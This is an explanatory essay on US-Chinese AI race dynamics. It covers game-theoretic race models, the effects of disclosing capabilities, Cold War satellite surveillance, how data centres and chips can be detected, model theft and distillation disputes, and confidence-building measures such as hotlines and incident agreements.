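In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the state with the better performance always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues kept most of their set-up, for two states, but let luck play a part. Writing k for a state's performance, x − s, they set the chance that state 1 wins at

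e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

where m is decisiveness, or how far a small lead raises the chance of winning. With a performance lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 65% if m is 6 and over 99% if m is 50. The earlier model is the limiting case in which m is infinite. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect low decisiveness when researchers are still searching widely for an approach that works, and high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an old one.

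Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because cutting corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. The effect is strongest for states that know they are evenly matched. In the model, each of these states chooses a safety of 2/(m × η), where m is decisiveness and η is enmity, up to a maximum of 1, which means taking every precaution. With an enmity of 0.9, their safety is 1 when m is 2, about 0.37 when m is 6, and 0.11 when m is 20.

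As decisiveness falls, risk drops faster under public information than under private information, because states that don't know where they stand respond less sharply. A weak state may still hope that its rival is weaker, and a strong one cannot be sure that it is safely ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure is safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

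The reversal is a sound general point, but the threshold of 6 applies only to that example. With the same μ and enmity but infinite decisiveness, the two risks differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, as the table's second row shows, so any extra danger from disclosure above 6 almost disappears in extremely decisive races. With a μ of 1, disclosure is slightly safer even at infinite decisiveness. The published article also gives a condition for disclosure to be more dangerous in that limit. At an enmity of 0.9, the condition requires μ to be above 2.84, but the formulas for the two risks put the crossover at about 1.44.

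A decisiveness of 6 is not especially low, since at that value a state that dropped every precaution would beat an equally capable state that kept them all 99.8% of the time. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, and Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to quantify. Their argument suggests that decisiveness would be high if progress came mainly from running known methods on more chips, and lower if progress depended on finding new methods, as it partly did for DeepSeek's R1.

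### Do the historical cases fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases, sorted by whether capabilities were public and how large the gap was.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | Race for long-range missiles: high risk |
| Public information | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

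The space race is the best example. Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried. A launch failed in December and another succeeded in January 1958. But Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that this race was probably less dangerous than many others, so it is better evidence of haste than of a threat of disaster.

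The missile race is weaker evidence. In the published account, Soviet leaders hoped boasting would persuade the Americans to give up. The Americans had no proof either way, but believed they were behind and raced. In an August 2023 draft by Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet leaders instead went slowly because they knew they were ahead. Because the case can support both readings, it doesn't test the model much. The published article suggests that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race, yet the American build-up continued after the missile gap turned out not to exist.

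South Africa began its secret weapons programme in 1971, had its first bomb in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that secrecy avoided a race, but the rivals they discuss are the two superpowers, which already had enormous arsenals and were not racing against South Africa. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty case, states such as Argentina and Brazil could have built bombs and chose not to, but the treaty offered them peaceful nuclear technology in return, and they had reason to fear retaliation if they tried. These rewards and penalties may explain their restraint at least as well as the knowledge that they were far behind.

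The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to the argument about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and they spent much more on it. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would have made it hurry anyway.

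### What the simple models leave out

These models assume that two states with fixed capabilities compete once for a single prize, but real laboratories can steal from each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all of its exercises and often surprised the victims late in the game. A government that learns how far ahead its rival is may therefore steal the rival's weights or secrets instead of relaxing.

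A laggard may also keep taking risks because it hates or fears the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) write that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is not very capable, the laggard will wait until it has caught up before using a risky technology. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also describes a leader that may pause from a position of strength and a laggard that is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. If these models are right, publicizing a large lead could make a bitter rival more reckless. The models exclude war, so they don't account for the chance that the laggard would respond with a preventive attack.

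The value of winning is also uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* questions whether winning would let a state dominate the losers completely. If governments came to share that doubt, enmity in the model's sense would fall, because they would expect less harm from coming second.

The basic model also assumes that only the winner's technology can cause a disaster, although a losing state's AI could do harm as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model to include harm from the loser. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state gets less protection from its own care, so it takes less. In the no-information case, with the values from their example and infinite decisiveness, each state's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.44 and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 56%.

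Even with full disclosure, two governments could read the same test results and disagree about who was ahead, or about how much danger a missing precaution added. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that people who are trying to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In a single contest, neither state can reward the other for being careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study a continuing race in which each developer can change its speed at any time. The developers are profit-seeking companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which capabilities can grow. A disaster can happen only while the leading developer's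 capability is ahead of safety research.

The developers can race at full speed or "pace", advancing no faster than safety research does. Let α be the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If both start level with safety research, they can sustain pacing only when a measure of the danger from racing is at least (1 − g) × (α − β). Racing remains a stable outcome until the danger passes (1 − g) × α. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, those limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, either outcome is possible. Both developers would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race.

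Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a developer's progress stays hidden until it releases a model, six months after finishing it. If keeping pace with safety research means working at half speed, a developer that secretly raced for those six months would gain a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival could react. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, pacing breaks down if the delay is longer than a certain maximum. At low levels of danger, developers race even if they can see each other's progress. At high levels, they can sustain pacing whatever the delay, because racing would be too dangerous even against a rival that paced.

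This conclusion differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues because they model a single contest, in which each side learns only how close its rival is and can respond only by adjusting how much risk it takes. In a continuing race, each side also learns whether its rival has slowed down, so it can make its own restraint depend on the other's.

Openness can still backfire in a continuing race. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops developing can never start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is very long, both companies may race until a disaster happens. Faster news eventually helps, but it also reduces what each company loses by waiting to see the other stop first. So when the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, a modest improvement in transparency can eliminate an outcome in which both would have stopped at once,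 while a further improvement restores it.

### What this means for openness about AI

The danger of revealing a lead depends on the size of the lead relative to the time a laboratory could save by dropping its precautions. As an invented example, suppose one country is six months ahead and a laboratory could save a year by skipping all safety work. The model divides the lead by the time saved, which gives a gap of 0.5. With an enmity of 0.9 and infinite decisiveness, making that gap public leads to a 44% chance of disaster. If skipping the work would save only three months, the gap is 2 and neither side has a reason to cut corners. So knowing that the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones is not enough to tell whether publishing the exact lead would calm the race or intensify it.

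If a government published its capabilities only when its lead was large, a rival that understood this policy would infer from its silence that the lead was small. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest sharing technology with weak laggards, or paying them, so that they have less reason to race. They also warn against hype. A government that wrongly believes progress is fast and certain will think the race more decisive than it is, and may give up precautions for very little gain.

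The case for openness is stronger when openness shows a rival what a developer is doing now, such as whether it has slowed down, than when it only shows which side is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could reveal progress before a model's release and so shorten the time in which a developer could race unnoticed. But evidence of a slowdown will usually also show how capable the developer already is. If it shows that the two sides are almost level, it would help only if they could respond by slowing down together.

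## What can spies and satellites find out without the rival's consent?

Restraint can reassure a rival only if the rival can see it, and in most arms races neither side has agreed to be observed. During the Cold War, each superpower watched the other without its consent, and in time this worked fairly well for missiles and bombers, which are large and have to be kept somewhere. The data centre is the one part of an AI project that is similarly large and physical, but most of what a rival would want to know about the project is on the computers inside.

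### From spy flights to tolerated satellites

From the late 1940s, the United States sent agents into the Soviet Union with forged papers, but the KGB caught most of them, and the effort ended in 1954, according to Muszyński-Sulima. American maps of some Soviet regions still dated from the time of the tsars. The US Air Force then released 516 balloons with cameras to drift across the Soviet Union. It recovered 54, and only 34 of those carried useful photographs.

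At Geneva in 1955, Eisenhower also asked for Soviet consent. He proposed an "Open Skies" agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military sites and let each other's aircraft fly over them. Khrushchev refused. He had less to gain from the exchange because Soviet spies already had good access to American secrets.

Starting in 1956, the CIA's U-2 aircraft flew over the Soviet Union without permission, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Their photographs of the main bomber bases showed no Bison bombers, when the Air Force believed there were about 100. Soviet radar tracked the flights, and Eisenhower thought them so risky that he allowed almost none in 1958 and 1959. On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2, and the Soviets captured its pilot. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, and Eisenhower never approved another flight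 over the Soviet Union.

Corona, the first successful spy satellite programme, took over that August. Each satellite dropped its exposed film in a capsule, which an aircraft caught in mid-air. The first twelve launches failed and the thirteenth carried no film, but the fourteenth worked. Borowitz (2021) notes that this mission collected more imagery of the Soviet Union in two days than the U-2 had. Sputnik had already crossed the United States without permission, which made it awkward for Moscow to insist that satellites needed it.

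Cloud and delay limited the use of satellite photographs. In September 1962 cloud hid Cuba from a satellite launched specially to photograph it. Film also took days to reach an analyst, too long to warn of an attack, so the Air Force built the Midas satellites to detect the heat of missile launches. Sunlight reflected from clouds often triggered false alarms in their sensors.

Photographs also could not show how well a missile worked. During a test, a missile radios its speed, fuel flow and other measurements to its engineers, and American stations in Turkey and Iran recorded those signals. From June 1960 an American satellite also picked up the pulses of Soviet air-defence radars. Human sources helped analysts interpret what they saw. Manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, the Soviet colonel who had called the missile gap a hoax, helped them identify the missiles in Cuba.

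By 1972 the two governments relied on this surveillance enough to protect it. That year the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Under both, each side would check compliance by its own "national technical means", a deliberately vague phrase that covers satellites, radars and listening stations. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or defeat them by deliberate concealment, although neither had to change its existing construction practices. The US government did not publicly admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from space.

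### Do satellites make war less likely?

In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2010 to test whether reconnaissance satellites help keep the peace. Military disputes that killed many people were significantly less likely if either the potential attacker or the potential target had satellites, and the effect was strongest if both did. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they write that the result held after they accounted for power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

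Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but satellite reconnaissance works even though everyone knows about it, so Early and Gartzke call it "public" espionage. They argue that an attacker who knows satellites are overhead cannot count on surprise, and that a state that expects a warning has less reason to strike first out of fear. Secret intelligence, by contrast, can tempt a government to attack. If it finds a weakness in its enemy's defences and mentions it in negotiations, the enemy will fix it, so the discovery is more useful for an attack than for a bargain.

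The finding is suggestive, but "significantly" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, not that the effect is large. The countries with satellites were also mostly rich, well armed or both, and statistical controls adjust only for measured differences.

A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote on the political science site Good Authority that satellites could show the "what" of the Russian build-up but not the "why". Many observers thought the build-up was a bluff. After the invasion, Early and Gartzke accepted in an article for 360info that a generally effective deterrent still sometimes fails.

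The argument applies only partly to AI. Governments can watch data centres openly from space, and each side knows the other is doing so. But Early and Gartzke's mechanism works only if an attacker must gather forces where satellites can photograph them. A cyberattack on a data centre, or a sudden advance inside one, does not require such a visible build-up.

### When a spy can count bombs and also copy them

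Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project supplied information that helped the Soviet Union catch up with the United States and could also correct a misjudgement of American strength. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the plutonium bomb to his Soviet contact in enough detail for others to build it. He also reported how fast American plants were producing uranium-235 and plutonium, from which Soviet officials could work out roughly how many bombs the United States might have.

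The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one, but historians can only estimate how much time spying saved. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months or more. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), puts it at one to two years. Two facts suggest the saving was no larger. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium and produce plutonium, and officials who distrusted the stolen material had Soviet scientists check it.

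Theft could save a rival more work with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. A country that stole a bomb design still needed plutonium, which took years to make. Stolen model weights are the finished product, so a thief with enough chips could run the model almost at once. The thief would still need methods, staff and compute to build the next model.

### What an AI project shows from outside

Analysts can use high-resolution satellite images to identify a large data centre and track its construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the features to look for: a big hall with a flat, often pale roof, rows of backup generators along its walls, an electrical substation, and cooling towers with large round fans. A similar building surrounded only by lorries is probably a warehouse. At sites in Memphis and the United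 Arab Emirates, a series of images showed that construction did not always match what the companies had announced.

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At an assumed $100, weekly images of 100 sites, each covering five square kilometres, would cost about $2.6 million a year, a trivial sum for a government.

The cooling and power equipment gives a rough idea of how much compute a site can support, but the chips are indoors, so an analyst cannot count them or identify their type. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI, which maps these sites from public sources, as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who uses it or how much. Knowing who owns a site does not show what it is used for either. Alperovitch told a congressional committee in 2026 that Chinese law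 can compel any company operating in China to help the country's military and intelligence services.

Chinese companies use some computing power abroad, which even a perfect map of data centres in China would not show. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips through a Japanese cloud provider, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in South-East Asia. These rentals were neither secret nor illegal at the time.

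Records of chip shipments also help, but only to a limited extent. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, used Chinese procurement notices and Asian trade data to trace at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, to Chinese universities and institutes. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the price the universities paid, the chips and shipments together amount to roughly 500 chips, whereas Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that American authorities have also secretly placed location trackers in some suspect shipments.

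Scientific papers and job moves may hint at a laboratory's methods, and sometimes a halt in publishing is also a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A lack of publications is a weaker clue today, because AI companies also keep methods secret from each other for commercial reasons.

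None of these sources reveals a new algorithm, the abilities of an unreleased model or the purpose of a particular workload. A government needs someone inside the company or a way into its computers to learn those things.

### Could a state hide a large AI project?

Satellites are good at finding known kinds of buildings, but a government that fears a secret project wants to know what they miss. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how this depends on a site's size, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same compute. The table gives the estimates for sites that nobody is trying to disguise.

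| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning on a 12-metre container | Not by its appearance |

The 10-megawatt line comes from a single open study, in which an automatic classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state that hides its site will make it harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a concealed site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be difficult to hide.

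How much a hidden site matters depends on what its chips could do. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Proposed treaties would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in about three days but take about eight years to reach the highest.

Secret data centers will get harder to detect as chips improve, because the same amount of compute will need less power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) cites an estimate that chips deliver about 1.6 times as much performance per watt each year. If that continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site could hold about ten times as much compute as it can now. Monitoring the electricity grid might not reveal such a site, because a state might be able to power it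 with its own reactor, like those on some aircraft carriers, which can generate 100 megawatts or more.

Searching also produces false alarms. Suppose that ten hidden sites lie among 10,000 buildings of the right size, and that an image search flags nine of the ten along with 2% of the other buildings. Analysts would have about 209 suspect buildings, about 200 of them false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that satellite images and open sources would be particularly useful combined with inspections of suspect sites. Without inspections, a government has to narrow the list with spies and intercepted messages, or remain uncertain.

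Another approach is to start from the factories and account for every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had mapped large data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden project, but it is far more than a frontier laboratory would have needed a few years ago.

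An agreement would considerably narrow the gap left by spies and satellites. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a joint US-Chinese regime, would use manufacturers' customer records to find chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them, and that a secret program using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. About 300,000 chips make up 1.5% of today's stock.

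The estimate of a decade is much less certain than the count. It assumes that compute largely determines the speed of progress, so a secret project that stole good algorithms or discovered its own could be faster. *Additional research for Plan A* says that its own team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

### Theft and distillation

American and Chinese accusations about AI espionage mostly concern copying. The Cipher Brief describes the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who went on trial in January 2026 for stealing AI trade secrets. A jury convicted him later that month. The article also reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected Chinese state-sponsored hackers using AI to break into corporate networks with little human help. This suggests that such spying will become cheaper.

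Spies may also have easier physical access to data centres than companies realise. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies often rent space in the same building, where an intruder could plant a device near a competitor's machines instead of hacking them from abroad.

Another dispute is about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and distill it. American officials have also accused Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale, and Chinese officials have rejected the charge.

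Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right. Anthropic holds the account records, and a customer who sends a model millions of questions might be collecting training data, testing the model or running a product on it. Even if the accusations are accurate, they do not show how much the copying helped. Distillation can copy much of a model's behaviour, but not its weights or the methods that produced them.

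The Chinese companies would also have learned a great deal from the exchanges about what Claude could do. Anyone can question a released model, including a government that wants to measure a rival's progress. In testimony to a US commission on relations with China, Lohn (2026) pointed out that because Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. Withholding a model stops a rival from distilling it but gives the rival a new reason to steal it.

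### Better security leaves the rival guessing

Leading AI companies are not yet well protected against a determined state. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report concluding that intruders could steal or spy on models in the best American data centres, and that cheap attacks could disable the buildings for months. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* adds that an attacker may be able to infer encryption keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

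According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, full protection against theft would have to withstand state organisations with more than 1,000 specialists, running years-long operations that combine hacking, recruited staff and tampered hardware. The researcher who led a RAND report on the subject thought that an American crash programme would need the highest of RAND's five security levels to keep out a rival like China.

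Security of that kind would protect the weights, but it would also shut out spies who could have reported that nothing alarming was happening. In the running example from earlier sections, a boom in data-centre construction put the chance of a secret sprint at 27%, just above the 25% at which an attack began to look worthwhile. If the sharper signal in that example comes from a source inside the laboratory, and the source finds no sign of a sprint, the estimate falls to 4%. If a peaceful laboratory expels the source, its rival has only the construction boom to go on, and the estimate stays at 27%.

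A government can hardly let a rival's spy stay in place, since a spy well placed to reassure the rival is also well placed to steal the model weights. If the theft lets the rival catch up, the race models discussed earlier suggest that both sides may have more reason to cut corners. Strong security seems the better choice on balance, because theft does certain and lasting damage, while a spy's reassurance may never reach anyone who believes it. But tighter security will probably make the rival more suspicious, so the government would do well to offer other evidence to reassure it.

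### How this compares with agreed verification

Most figures for agreed verification are projections, since no such system exists for AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, or perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. They also report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large sites that governments could declare.

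| | Unilateral monitoring | Agreed verification |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for commercial images, high for spy satellites and agents | Billions of dollars at first, but a small share of what data centres cost |
| Coverage | Large sites and most chip owners, but little about what the chips are doing | The use of chips at declared sites, with hidden sites still to find |
| Credibility to third parties | Depends on trust in the accuser, unless the images are public | Probably higher, because both sides accepted the method in advance |
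| Risk of provocation | Low for satellites, high for aircraft, agents and hacking | Low while both sides cooperate, though a refused inspection can start a crisis |

In October 1962 the American ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council convincing photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State showed the Council satellite images and played intercepted conversations as evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes that had already ended. Other governments could not check how the Americans had interpreted the material, and after 2003 they had good reason to doubt the next such presentation.

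Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* notes that government leaders once decided whether the public would see satellite images. Commercial satellites have partly changed this. Lin-Greenberg and a co-author report in *Private Eyes in the Sky* that, in survey experiments, commercial images shifted public opinion and could strengthen or weaken the effect of what a government said. For AI, such images could persuade outsiders that a data centre exists or that work on it has stopped, but they could not prove that the chips inside were training a forbidden model.

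Unlike treaty inspections, unilateral monitoring doesn't depend on the rival's continued goodwill. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. Inspections had ended by the time the treaty expired in 2026, but both countries could still monitor each other by satellite.

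## What do confidence-building measures achieve, and which exist for AI?

Confidence-building measures give rival governments a routine way to explain their actions to each other. A government watching by satellite still has to guess what its rival's activity means, and often the rival could just tell it. The measures require less of each side than an arms treaty does. They suit misunderstandings that both sides want to avoid, such as mistaking a collision between warships for an attack.

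| Measure | How it works | Error it mainly reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Faster communication | Leaders can ask about an event, or explain it, before anyone responds | False alarms in a crisis |
| Advance notice | A state announces a missile test or military exercise beforehand | False alarms about routine activity |
| Rules for encounters | Crews know how to behave when they meet, and what to expect | Accidents, and gestures that look like attacks |
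| Observation | Foreign officers or aircraft see the activity for themselves | False alarms and missed warnings |

Advance notice can also reduce missed warnings. Once all sides have promised to announce large exercises, troops who gather unannounced look more suspicious, and an attacker who announces an exercise gives up some surprise. But this works only if honest governments give notice almost every time.

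### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode a long letter in which Khrushchev offered a way out. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, known as the hotline. It used teleprinters, which sent typed text by cable, rather than the red telephone shown in films. Written messages were harder to mistranslate than speech and gave leaders time to think.

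Leaders first relied on the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and an American carrier in the Mediterranean sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate. Nobody can show that the war would have spread without this message, but it removed one obvious way that could have happened. Two days later Kosygin used the hotline to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance in Syria.

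A hotline lets leaders communicate quickly, but it doesn't stop them from lying. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, even though Soviet forces had just killed the head of that government.

Messages can also fail to reach the people who need them. In January 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that it had told Russia and other countries about weeks earlier. The notice never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible missile attack. President Yeltsin's aides opened the case he would have used to order a nuclear response. The alarm ended when the rocket's path took it away from Russia.

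### Rules for ships that meet at sea

American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea throughout the 1960s. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Both navies wanted to stop losing people and ships this way, and in May 1972 their governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Captains were to stay clear of the other navy's formations, signal their movements with an agreed code, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The agreement did not limit either fleet's size or where it could sail. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

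Sean Lynn-Jones, in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), found that serious incidents became much rarer. Relations were already improving in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the decline. But crews mostly kept to the rules in October 1973, when the two fleets shadowed each other in the Mediterranean during another Arab-Israeli war, and the annual meetings continued through the hostility of the early 1980s. Lynn-Jones partly credits the lack of publicity, which let naval officers settle complaints without politicians using the meetings to make a point.

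The rules could not prevent a collision that one side wanted. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that had entered Soviet-claimed waters in the Black Sea. The Soviet crews had radioed a warning first, so the collision was not the result of a misunderstanding.

The United States and China have had less success. They agreed in 1998 to hold regular consultations on safety at sea, but when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official by phone. In August 2022, China cancelled several military dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. These refusals fit Weisiger's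 point that leaving a call unanswered can show resolve.

### Exercises, observers and Open Skies

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states from Europe and North America promised at least 21 days' notice of manoeuvres by more than 25,000 troops. Inviting foreign observers was optional. In September 1981 the Soviet Union held an exercise with many more troops than that close to Poland, where the trade union Solidarity was challenging communist rule. Soviet officials announced the exercise but left out the number of troops, which the Helsinki text required them to give. Able Archer 83, the NATO exercise behind the war scare of 1983, was a rehearsal for headquarters staff and moved too few troops to need notice.

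The Stockholm Document of 1986 was stricter. States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, invite observers to those with more than 17,000 troops, and publish a calendar of the following year's exercises. Any member could demand to inspect a suspicious activity, and the host could not refuse. American officers made the first such inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

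A government that wanted to mislead could still report numbers just below the limits. Under a later version of these rules, the Vienna Document, states had to invite observers to exercises of 13,000 troops or more. Before their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus announced about 12,700. Western officials thought the true number was several times higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the same document to ask Russia to explain the troops on its border, and Russia did not answer. Its silence was a clue, but Ukraine and its allies could already see the troops. They needed to know whether Russia would invade, and no agreement to exchange military information required Russia to tell them.

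The Open Skies Treaty revived a proposal that Khrushchev had rejected in 1955. Governments signed it in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Its 34 members could fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory at 72 hours' notice. The aircraft carried cameras sharp enough to tell a tank from a lorry, and every member could obtain the pictures. Members made more than 1,500 flights. The United States already had better pictures from its own satellites, so the treaty mainly helped allies that had no satellites and governments that wanted evidence they could discuss openly with others.

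Russia restricted observation flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia, and the Trump administration cited these restrictions when it left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. The treaty may have been useful before these departures, but it no longer covered either country when the danger in Europe was greatest.

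### Proposals for AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted this experience to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that armed forces would rush untested systems into use, and that machines might escalate a clash faster than people could stop it. They proposed an "autonomous incidents" agreement, modelled on the 1972 deal, that would set rules for encounters involving uncrewed ships and aircraft. When an uncrewed ship comes too close, there is no captain on board to apologise by radio, and the other side can't tell whether the cause was a programming error or an order. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles, keeping them out of certain areas, agreeing on testing standards, and promising that people would keep control of nuclear launch decisions.

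*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues, reports on a workshop about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. OpenAI and a research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, held the workshop in 2023. The report discusses crisis hotlines, sharing reports of incidents, labels for AI-generated content, joint exercises, joint attempts to make models misbehave, shared data and tests, and system cards, which describe what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Companies could do much of this themselves without a treaty.

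| Proposal | Source | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Horowitz and Scharre | The US and Chinese presidents affirmed it in 2024, with no means of checking |
| A code of conduct for military AI | Horowitz and Scharre | More than 50 states had endorsed an American-led declaration by late 2024, but not China |
| An autonomous incidents agreement | Horowitz and Scharre | No known US-Chinese agreement |
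| A crisis hotline | Shoker and colleagues | The US and China agreed on a channel in September 2026, but have not announced that it is working |
| Incident sharing | Shoker and colleagues | Some domestic reporting rules, and a US-Chinese promise to communicate |
| System cards | Shoker and colleagues | Common practice among leading American developers |
| Shared testing methods | Both reports | The US expects to exchange practices with China |

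Governments and companies have made the most progress on the measures that restrict them least. A statement about nuclear weapons repeated existing American policy, and companies publish system cards partly for their customers. There has been less progress on rules for uncrewed ships, which would restrict how navies use those ships every day.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first governmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and announced no joint result. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and jointly affirmed for the first time that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The promise required no change in American policy, but China had previously been reluctant to make it. Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check whether the promise is being kept.

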